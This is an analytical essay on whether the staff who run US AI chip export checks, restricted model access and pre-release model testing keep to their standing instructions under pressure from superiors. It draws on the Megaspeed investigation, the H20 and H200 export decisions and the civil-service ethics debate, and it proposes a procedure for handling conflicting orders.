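# Whether the staff who run AI export controls, model access and safety audits keep to their rules under pressure

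## The staff who operate AI controls and what they are told to do

Governments and companies control advanced AI at several points between the chip factory and the user. The United States requires a licence before anyone ships the most powerful AI chips to China. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI let only vetted customers use some models. Government centres and private firms test new models for dangerous abilities, often before release.

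All of these controls need people to visit the data centre where the chips should be, read the customer's application, or write up the test. These people are the control staff, and their standing instructions are the law, regulation, contract or published policy that tells them what to do in general. A well-drafted export rule achieves very little if the officer who should check a shipment has learned that their superiors don't want it checked.

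### Checking where the chips went

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and issues the export licences. Its officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are in the place and with the user the exporter named. Some checks happen before BIS grants a licence, to establish that the buyer is genuine, but most happen after the goods have shipped.

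The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how staff should check a shipment such as a batch of AI chips sent to a company in Hong Kong. An export compliance specialist reviews shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports, identifies the shipment as risky and notifies an export control officer, who visits the company to look for the chips. The specialist then proposes one of three ratings to a supervisor. Favourable means that the company is using the chips as the licence allows. Unfavourable means that there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. Unverified means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or could not be found. Internal guidance gives the specialist ten days to submit a favourable result for closure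 and five days for either of the others. After an unfavourable rating, the specialist must open an investigative lead. Companies rated unfavourable or unverified go on a watch list.

The staff's standing instructions come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Export Administration Regulations beneath it, and then manuals and deadlines. BIS does not always write its own rules. When it tightened the rules on renting out advanced chips through overseas data centres in November 2026, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Commerce Department employs the officers and specialists and can dismiss them, within the limits that civil-service law sets for career staff. The under secretary and assistant secretary above them are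 political appointees whom the president can remove at will.

BIS also helps to maintain the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. Several agencies decide together whom to add or remove. Listed organisations can still receive controlled goods under licence, so the list's effect depends heavily on how freely BIS grants licences. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The bureau's current leaders have an obvious interest in that comparison, but it suggests how much licensing practice can change while the list stays in force.

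BIS has a small staff for all this work. The bureau grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in fiscal year 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Enforcement had 247 of the 585 positions, and about 9 percent of the 585 were vacant. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that enforcement had 299 positions in July 2026, and he asked Congress for 669.

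About 150 of the enforcement staff were criminal investigators in June 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). These special agents have law-enforcement powers and pursue suspected violations. Field agents carried an average of more than twenty cases each, compared with six to ten for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations.

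Sources differ on the number of officers abroad. BIS had 12 in June 2025, in ten cities including Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reported that a congresswoman counted only 11 at a hearing in February 2026. Five months later Kessler put the number at 25, with a request for 65. The higher figure may reflect fast recruitment or a broader category of staff, since Kessler spoke of "enforcement officials" and the lower figures refer to export control officers. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Its officers abroad did about 88 percent of them, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers.

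### Letting a customer use a restricted model

The employee who grants access to a model works for the developer. Anthropic offers its strongest model only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who apply through the trusted access programs described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When a hospital's security team applies, the employee has to judge whether the applicant is who it claims to be and whether its work fits the programme. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted defenders reduced safeguards on other models too. A wrong approval could therefore give an attacker a very good tool for finding security holes. OpenAI vets security researchers in a similar way.

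Employees who control model access take their standing instructions from company policy and customer contracts. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff without giving a reason. They can also rewrite their own policies, which leaves access employees in a weaker position than export officers. An executive who dislikes an answer given under the current policy can often legitimately change the policy by the next day.

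Governments can add their own instructions. BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company alone without a published general rule. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one to Anthropic. It required a licence before the company gave any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, and its access staff were in effect operating a US export control. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5.

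### Testing a model before release

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examines advanced models, often before their release, for abilities that affect national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers take part voluntarily, and the centre has no power to block a release.

An evaluator at CAISI receives an unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that the tests can measure its full capabilities, and reports how the model behaved. CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The evaluator's standing instructions include those agreements, as well as directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

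The Commerce Department employs the evaluators and can dismiss them. The centre also has little protection. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from May 2026, noted that Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing and that one director had lost the job after four days. Private auditors do similar work under contract. Their clients cannot dismiss an audit firm's evaluators, but they can give the next contract to another firm.

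It is less clear who gives CAISI's staff their orders. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An evaluator with both a formal and an informal superior may well get different orders from each.

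### Compliance is not obedience

For control staff, compliance means following standing instructions, while obedience means doing what the person currently in charge asks. Usually both require the same action, because most orders from superiors apply the rules to a case. They conflict when a superior wants an exception, such as one shipment left unchecked or one customer approved, without changing the rule.

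Superiors may change the rules, and staff who follow a properly changed rule are complying. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on exports of chips and model weights, and planned to rescind it. An officer who stopped enforcing the rule after that was following a decision that anyone could read, criticise or challenge in court.

In silent non-enforcement, a rule stays in force but staff do not apply it, and nobody records a decision not to. The inspector general's audit found a small example that management had not known about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Auditors found 99 of them still open in the case system, including 23 that had never taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13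 cases, staff had not put parties with bad results on the watch list, and in five they had not started preliminary investigations.

The inspector general blamed weak oversight, and a supervisor pointed to software that cannot send reminders. There is no suggestion that anyone pressured the staff. An empty enforcement file doesn't by itself show pressure, because outsiders can't easily tell whether 23 missing checks were forgotten or whether someone wanted them missed.

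Staff can follow their standing instructions and still misuse the discretion those instructions leave them. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected about one in ten thousand exports to China and Hong Kong for a check. With so few selections, a specialist could pass over a well-connected importer for years without breaking any rule that an auditor could point to. Under the guidelines, specialists are supposed to look for risk, and an importer's government connections do not reduce it. An assessment of compliance should therefore consider why a specialist made a choice as well as whether the rules formally allowed it.

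Instructions can also conflict. The letter to Anthropic treated remote use of a model as an export. Yet BIS had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, on the basis that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, reports that the opinions were still on the BIS website. An Anthropic customer has sued to have the letter set aside. Anthropic's access staff had a signed order that cited a statute and carried penalties, so it seems right to count it among their standing instructions unless a court sets it aside or the department withdraws it. A BIS officer handling the licence application had a harder problem, because the department's own positions conflicted.

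### Pressure and outside backing

Pressure is an attempt by someone with power over control staff to make them depart from standing instructions that have not changed. A supervisor applies pressure by telling a specialist to leave a particular importer off the list of visits when the guidelines have not changed. Seeking a favourable answer is not pressure in itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos. This would become pressure if one of them persuaded an executive to tell the access team to skip the vetting.

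NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel wrote to the Commerce investigators examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and mentioned that Kessler had authorised the contact. There is no evidence that Kessler asked the investigators to change anything, but they were uneasy enough to decline a meeting.

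Outside backing is legal, political or financial support from outside the office that makes it safe and effective for staff to follow their standing instructions. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) summarises a 2025 amendment to the Export Control Reform Act that requires BIS to report to congressional committees every year on matters including end-use checks. An officer whose superior wants fewer checks can now reply that Congress will see how many were done.

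Funding also supports staff, but in a more limited way. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress in its *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (April 2026) to pay for more enforcement officers. More officers would ease the load on an agent with twenty-odd cases, but they would do little for one whose own department wanted a case dropped.

### What staff can do

Imagine that an officer visits a data centre and finds the chips missing, and that the specialist handling the file then hears from a superior that it would be better to leave the matter alone. The specialist has roughly seven options:

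- Apply the rule: propose an unfavourable rating within five days, open the lead and put the company on the watch list.
- Stall, by asking for one more document and then another. Staff can also stall the improper order, agreeing to it and never quite getting round to it.
- Drop the matter quietly, with no rating and no note of the reason.
- Refuse openly, and tell the superior that the guidance requires a lead.
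- Resign, which leaves the file to whoever inherits the desk.
- Report outside the office, for example to the inspector general, a committee of Congress or a journalist. The law does not protect all of these equally.
- Hand the work to another body, as when the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case.

People combine these options, and may well start with one and end with another. Other control staff have much the same options. An access employee can stall an application that an executive wants approved by Friday, and an evaluator can quietly drop a matter by leaving an awkward result out of the report. Stalling and quiet dropping deserve particular suspicion from anyone judging such an office, because both can leave rules silently unenforced without anyone having to say no.

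Theft and espionage by insiders do not belong on the list. An employee who copies a model's weights for a foreign government, or an officer who takes a smuggler's bribe to lose a file, also departs from instructions. But in those cases the employer normally wants the rule kept and is being deceived, so closer supervision, background checks and access logs are reasonable defences. When staff are under pressure, their superiors or a paying client want them to depart from the rule, so giving superiors more control over staff would make things worse.

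## Deciding which orders staff should follow and which they should refuse

The specialist whose superior would rather not pursue the missing chips has to identify the kind of order before choosing among those options. After a short phone call, the specialist may not know whether the superior is changing a rule, deciding which cases come first or asking staff to break the law.

### A procedure for conflicting orders

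When an order conflicts with standing instructions, staff can ask four questions.

1. Does the person giving the order have authority to change the rule? A commerce secretary can change an export regulation and a field supervisor can't. If the answer is yes, go to question 2. If it is no, go to question 3, because someone who cannot change a rule may still be entitled to set priorities under it.
2. Has that person changed the rule in the required form? For a regulation, this usually means publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. If so, comply. Staff who think the new rule is a mistake can object and then comply. If not, go to question 3.
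3. Does the order fall within lawful discretion over priorities? If so, comply, object if need be, and note in the file what the order was and who gave it. If not, go to question 4.
4. Is the order plainly unlawful? If so, refuse and say why. If it is only doubtful, ask for it in writing, with its legal basis. If an official with authority over the matter signs it, object and comply. If nobody will sign, the standing instructions have not changed and staff should go on applying them.

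Suppose the superior says only that the missing-chips file can wait. The guidance still requires the specialist to open a lead after an unfavourable rating, so the specialist should open one. The superior can then give it the lowest priority, with a note of who made that decision. If the superior instead asks for a favourable rating, the specialist should refuse, because the chips were not there and knowingly making a false entry in a federal record is a crime. Superiors can decide only what to do about a finding. An evaluator should likewise refuse a request to alter a test result.

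Asking for an order in writing makes the superior either take responsibility for it or drop it. The Megaspeed investigators did something similar when they forwarded an email from Nvidia's general counsel to Kessler, the head of the bureau. Within hours he told them to keep handling the case by the book, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, which carried Bloomberg's account. His reply gave them a record they could keep.

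If staff must act before a reply comes, they should take whichever course is easier to undo. BIS can issue a delayed licence next week, but it can't recall chips that have already reached a buyer in China. Because this advice usually favours delay, staff could use it to stall, so an office that adopts it should also set a deadline of a few days for the reply.

The word "plainly" in the last question matters because control staff are not judges, and even lawyers disagree about orders such as the Anthropic letter. France's civil service code has a stricter test, releasing officials from obedience only when an order is both manifestly unlawful and likely to do serious harm to a public interest. Chauvet (2015), in *Obedience/Disobedience and Civil Servants*, points out that under such rules the law has to protect the administration from disobedience, but may also have to protect an official who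 obeyed an order that he or she should have ignored.

Hemmer (2014) argues in *Civil Servant Suits* that American officials have a right to resist unlawful orders under both statute and common law, although they rarely use it and few people understand it. He would let them ask a court whether an order is lawful before they have to choose between the law and their jobs. Critics may worry that almost any executive order could then end up before a judge, but he thinks this danger is overstated. A lawsuit could settle a lasting dispute over what a regulation means, but it would be far too slow for an order about a shipment due to leave within days.

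### Conscience or elected superiors

Most paths through the procedure end with staff following the order, though this may seem too meek for people guarding a dangerous technology. The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic argument for compliance in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). He argued that political leaders, rather than officials, are personally responsible for policy, and that an administration would fall apart if its members carried out only the orders they agreed with. An official who has objected and been overruled should therefore carry out the order as conscientiously as if he believed in it.

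One objection to Weber's defence of obedient officials is that it would excuse those who helped to commit atrocities. Weber's own account of authority partly answers this. In a modern state, he wrote, people obey because they accept the validity of legal rules, and "obedience is expected in discharging statutory obligations". On this account, officials have no duty to obey an order to break the statute. This answer fails if the statute itself is wicked, but control staff will much more often be ordered to depart from a tolerable law. Weber also observed that fear and hope of reward strongly motivate obedience in practice, but an officer who drops a case because he fears for his job can't claim Weber's defence.

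Weber's argument works only if political leaders can direct what officials do. The political scientist Carl Friedrich (1940), in *Public policy and the nature of administrative responsibility*, doubted that they could. He argued that officials make policy as they carry it out, and that much of it is technical. Legislators cannot foresee these choices or check more than a few afterwards. He concluded that a responsible official must also answer to public feeling and to the technical knowledge of the profession, which colleagues can use to judge the work. Chip controls fit this description because they depend on measures of processing power and memory bandwidth that few members of Congress could check.

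Herman Finer replied to Friedrich in 1941 in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government*. He argued that the public is entitled to get what it asks for, even when it is mistaken, and that it needs elected institutions to express what it wants, with the power to give orders and punish disobedience. Finer thought an official's private sense of duty could not replace this control, because nobody else can enforce it and officials who rely on it tend to become arrogant, however good their intentions. *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich-Finer debate* (Jackson, 2009) treats the dispute as one between Friedrich's concern with responsibility and Finer's with accountability.

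Friedrich's view is hard to apply when competent professionals disagree. Two experienced licensing officers may disagree about whether selling chips to China weakens the United States or keeps Chinese firms dependent on it, and no professional standard will settle the question. He could reply that standards settle many narrower questions. A second officer can revisit the data centre, and a second evaluator can rerun the test. That seems right, and is a good reason to leave findings to staff and policy to their superiors.

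Finer's view is harder to defend when superiors hide their orders. If the under secretary of commerce, who is not elected, quietly told staff to drop a case, their obedience would leave Congress, and perhaps the president, with less control over the bureau. Finer could answer that elected bodies must be able to see an order before they can hold anyone to account for it, which is why the procedure requires proper form and a signature. He did not dismiss conscience, but expected it to decay wherever political control was weak. On the whole, Finer's argument about who should set policy is the stronger one, provided that orders are recorded.

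### Open refusal

Some people would go much further than Friedrich. According to the Civitas Institute, Senator Kennedy read out a February 2026 post by Bier, a witness at a Senate hearing, which said that service members should refuse unethical orders "whether illegal or not". This would be a bad general rule for control staff. The two licensing officers who disagree about China could each think the other's policy unethical, and an exporter's chances would then depend on which officer handled the application.

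The legal scholar Jennifer Nou, in *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019), defends something narrower. She considers career officials who defy a directive from political appointees openly and in good faith, while acting in their official capacity. Go-slows and deliberate misunderstandings do not count. Michael Herz, reviewing her article for Jotwell, sets out her conditions:

- Appointees have stopped listening to career staff. Nou calls the healthy arrangement "reciprocal hierarchy", in which orders go down and expertise comes up.
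- The official has tried every internal remedy that has a chance of working.
- The official keeps to matters within his or her expertise and follows the norms of the profession.
- The official accepts the legal consequences.
- The order clearly violates a value such as legality, scientific integrity or morality.

BIS may come close to meeting the condition about listening. People familiar with the bureau described staff cut off from their counterparts in other agencies and little transparency about policy decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*. A BIS spokesperson replied that controlling the flow of information is normal in national security work. Even if the critics are right, poor consultation would not justify disobedience unless the other conditions were also met, and Nou herself concludes that it is usually hard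 to justify in practice.

Nou's critics ask why the official doesn't simply resign. She answers that resigning also harms the government and the person who leaves. In an enforcement office the harm to the government could be considerable, because the officer who resigns may be the only one who understands the case, and the successor may be easier to pressure. Her answer to the danger of backlash is weaker. Open defiance can prompt a president to tighten control over the whole civil service, including staff who never defied anyone. Staff can be punished for milder dissent too. Six former Environmental Protection Agency employees who were dismissed after signing a public letter are appealing, according to E&E News' *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning*.

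Herz objects that Nou asks how clear a violation is but not how serious, and he sensibly suggests adding a test of proportionality. An order to backdate a form by a day may be clearly improper, and an officer should refuse it, but it would hardly justify publicly opposing the department. Herz also notes that Nou leaves open whether officials ever have a duty to disobey. Under the procedure, an officer has a duty to refuse any order that would require a false finding or a crime, because the officer is bound by the same law as the superior.

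### The White House shelves the H20 controls

In April 2025 the Trump administration was ready to restrict exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet existing export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The White House then put the restrictions on hold, according to two anonymous sources in KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. One of them said the change came after Nvidia promised to invest in American AI data centres.

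Staff who had spent months preparing the restrictions may well have been appalled, but they should have complied, because the White House was entitled to decide against a new rule. BIS had not yet issued one, so exporters could still ship the H20 freely and officers had nothing to enforce. Staff could have objected in writing, but it would have been improper to hold up shipments as though the restrictions existed.

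The dinner makes the decision look bad, but it doesn't change whether officers should carry it out. If officers could disregard every decision that followed lobbying, they could disregard nearly all of them. Congress and the inspector general can investigate a suspicious motive, and an officer with evidence of a crime, such as a bribe, should take it to them.

Within days the policy was reversed again, and Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. From then on, if a superior had told an officer to let an unlicensed shipment through, the officer could have cited a rule against it.

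### The president approves H200 sales for a fee

The H200 is considerably more powerful. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The US government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, changed how officers review applications to export advanced chips to China and Macau. Officers had previously reviewed these applications under a presumption of denial. They would now consider each one on its merits if the chip fell below two performance limits and the exporter met a list of conditions. The exporter had to show that the exports would not delay chips for American customers.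 Its shipments of the product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely.

The rule cited the Export Control Reform Act as its legal basis, which allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to skip the usual public comment period. Kessler defended the change under his own name in a BIS press release, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". A licensing officer who thought the policy reckless therefore knew who had decided it, exactly what had changed and when, and the right course was to object and comply.

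Orders given in the five weeks between the announcement and the rule were harder to judge. A president's announcement does not amend a regulation, so the presumption of denial still applied, but BIS could approve an application despite it. If a superior told an officer just before Christmas to approve an H200 sale, the officer should have asked for the instruction in writing and could probably have complied once a senior official had signed it.

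The fee is the part most open to legal challenge. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for the consideration of a licence application. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds alongside the new rule. A tariff falls on imports, so this may have been a way to avoid those prohibitions. A licensing officer does not have to decide whether the fee is legal, but if a superior says to hold an application until Nvidia has paid, the officer should ask for the legal basis in writing before doing so.

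Even when a change of policy is lawful, officials can give improper orders in carrying it out. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals and in some cases told them to approve exports over other departments' objections. A 1995 executive order allows a department that loses such a dispute to appeal to more senior officials. If Kessler overruled the objections but left the departments free to appeal, staff could object and comply. If he told staff to issue a licence before the other departments had a chance to appeal, he was bypassing a rule that he had no power to change. It is unclear from the report which he did.

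Officers also had to keep enforcing the controls that the new rule left unchanged. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. It also reports that a Chinese university bought H200s in October while on a US export blacklist. An officer who learned of that purchase would still have had to check whether it was licensed, however much the president wanted H200 sales to go ahead.

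### A superior tells investigators not to name a firm

Bloomberg's sources said that BIS staff were told in 2025 not to mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary in external communications. The instruction came alongside restrictions on their contact with Nvidia. The Commerce Department has not said who imposed those restrictions or on what authority, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026).

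An under secretary can change export policy, but nobody changed the rules on diverting chips to China, and Megaspeed had no exemption from them. It is harder to decide whether the order fell within lawful discretion. Investigators often keep suspects' names confidential, and a superior can tell them not to talk to reporters. But "external communications" might also include a letter to a data centre's landlord, and an investigator who cannot name the tenant can hardly ask the landlord whether the tenant's servers are there.

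Staff should therefore have asked for the order in writing, with its scope, its reason and an end date. While they waited for an answer, they could have followed the order in dealing with the press and continued investigating. If they were then told to stop investigating, that order would not be plainly unlawful, because American courts have generally let agencies decide which violations to pursue since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*. Staff should then object, record who closed the case, and consider whether they could lawfully refer it elsewhere. Some frustrated BIS investigators began taking cases to the FBI, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Lutnick's spokesman called allegations of interference "completely false".

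The H20 and H200 decisions may have helped China's AI companies more than any order about Megaspeed, but for compliance it matters that neither decision made existing rules harder to apply. The White House shelved H20 controls that were not yet in force, and the H200 rule changed the terms for every exporter of such chips in a document that Congress could read and attack. The order about Megaspeed left the law unchanged but made it harder for staff to apply it to one company. If the case then lapsed, no official would have had to defend a decision to drop it.

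### A chief executive orders a safeguard removed

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive tells an employee who manages model access to remove a filter for one important customer by the end of the day. The filter stops the model from helping with cyberattacks. The employee can't assume the order is improper. A private company may change its policies, and its customers may press it to do so, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "all lawful uses" of AI models.

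The employee should first check who may amend the policy. If the chief executive may amend it alone, a signed amendment is enough, and the employee can object and comply. If the change requires approval from the board or from a keyholder, whose consent the system technically requires before anyone can remove a safeguard, the chief executive cannot authorize it alone. The employee should then leave the filter on and ask for the missing approval.

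Outside law can also limit the chief executive. No executive could have waived the licence requirement in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Under California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives the public a record, but the customer may have had the unfiltered model for several weeks by then.

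An employee who still thinks a properly approved change is dangerous can resign, or refuse and expect to be dismissed. The procedure would only ensure that the company made the decision knowingly.

### Staff who ignore a lawful change

An officer who keeps denying H200 licences because they think the old policy was wiser has also stopped complying. The officer may mean well and may even be right about the chips, but the exporter is entitled to a review under the published rule, and voters who dislike the result can't remove the officer. The same objection applies to staff who quietly stop enforcing a rule.

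This resistance can look like diligence. *Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes California motorists who protested a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit in 1993 by driving at exactly that speed, which infuriated the drivers behind them. An officer could apply the H200 conditions just as strictly, returning each application over a trivial gap in the supply figures. Careful checking is part of the job, but it becomes resistance when the officer would have accepted the same gap from an exporter whose sales seemed harmless.

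Leaders can also resist a change of policy, in either direction. Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion at least three times in 2026, in May, August and November, but Lutnick and Kessler held back, according to an Axios report in Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. Trump said "Let's get it done" at the November meeting. Afterward, Lutnick reportedly proposed to develop options to bring back, and other officials told him the president had already decided. A Commerce spokesperson denied one part of the account, that Lutnick had a confrontation with the Treasury secretary.

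If the report is accurate, Lutnick's duty was to object and then start the formal process for restricting the companies. A lower-ranking export officer had no such duty yet, because Trump's words in the Oval Office did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Until the department listed the company, the officer had to apply the existing rules to it.

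## How pressure reached US chip export enforcement in 2025 and 2026

By that November meeting, Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years. The company bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News, and investigators suspected that some of the chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies this. The case is unusually well documented. The government has published a short chronology and a House committee has summarised some testimony, but most of the detail about orders inside BIS comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

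### From the first inquiry to the Justice Department's request

The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, one of its executives. The departments have not published what the agents found. Megaspeed says that American, Malaysian and Nvidia inspections turned up no violations, according to NDTV Profit.

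Later that summer Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang and stopped her from leaving the country. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then called Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the bureau had been involved. It had not, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. Teter gave Congress his own account on 2 December 2026, reported in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He said he understood that Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" with Megaspeed. He said he spoke to a Megaspeed lawyer and to Huang, and shortly afterwards to Kessler, who directed him to the relevant enforcement officials.

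The officials told Teter it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an open investigation. One of them declined to meet him, and when Teter objected, they forwarded his email to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules.

The officials were right to refuse. They had asked Nvidia for sales records only a few months earlier, so the company was at least a witness. Nvidia's lawyer had also just spoken to the lawyer for Megaspeed, the suspect company, so anything the officials told him about the evidence could have reached Megaspeed, even unintentionally. Nvidia says it talks to officials to answer their questions, pass on information from the field and ask for guidance.

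In the weeks after Teter's first call, according to Bloomberg's sources, BIS staff had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval before contacting the company. The sources said no other company had such an arrangement. The requirement came with the order not to name Megaspeed externally. A BIS spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book".

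It is unclear whether Teter asked for any of this, and the timing alone doesn't show that he did. The reported rule limited what investigators could ask Nvidia. Kessler may have wanted a single channel to the company because its lawyer was contacting several officials at once, but that would have been a reason to limit Nvidia's questions to the investigators instead.

Investigators soon had good reason to question Nvidia further. The company visited 12 Megaspeed facilities in three countries, sent BIS its inventory checks and said in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg compared those figures with trade records and found that Nvidia had left out about 50,000 chips sold through hardware partners. Nvidia then said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia had listed said they did not have Megaspeed's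 equipment.

Accounts also differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments say it stopped in June 2025, while Teter testified that he ordered the block in October. He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that build servers with its chips about the block. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, worth about $787 million, that November. An officer who relied on the June date would have thought Megaspeed was no longer getting Nvidia's chips.

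In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. Bloomberg's sources said that BIS had enough evidence to act but has made no progress since the request. NDTV Profit, summarising a New York Times report, says that Justice also asked to take over the case after officials began to worry that Commerce's dealings with Nvidia could compromise it. The two departments' public chronology has Justice taking the lead after the June check and does not mention a pause.

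The prosecutors' request that BIS hold back may have been routine, since prosecutors often ask this of regulators so that a civil case doesn't expose their evidence. It may also have protected the case from Commerce. Either way, BIS stopped pursuing its own administrative measures, such as cutting Megaspeed off from American technology, and Megaspeed could keep buying it.

### How Commerce could delay an Entity List decision

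Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List was a way to restrict it without waiting for a prosecution. Under the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce shares that decision with the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. They decide through the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs.

Any member agency can propose adding a company to the list. The chair circulates the proposal, and the members must vote within 30 days unless they all agree to postpone. Adding a company takes a simple majority, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president.

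The committee can act without proof of smuggling if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

Commerce therefore has one vote in four or five, so it should not be able to block a listing that the others want. Yet International Business Times UK's *Not to Stab Each Other* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his own department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed. He told CNBC that "Commerce has the pen."

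Bessent's four agencies may not have had a majority on the committee, because the Trade Representative has no seat. If the Treasury took part, State, Defense and the Treasury had three of the five votes, which was enough. Without the Treasury, State and Defense had two of four and needed Energy's vote, and Bessent did not mention Energy's position. It is not publicly known whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November 2026.

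There may have been no vote because the 30-day deadline begins only when the chair circulates the proposal. A chair who doesn't want a listing can ask for more evidence, send the draft back for rewording or set it aside, all without starting the deadline. After a vote, BIS still has to write the amendment and send it to the Federal Register. The regulations treat the committee's decision as clearance to publish but set no date, and exporters can keep shipping as before until the amendment is published. The appeals don't help much either. If Trump did approve action in May and August, as Axios reported, the other agencies already had the president's support and were still waiting for Commerce to act.

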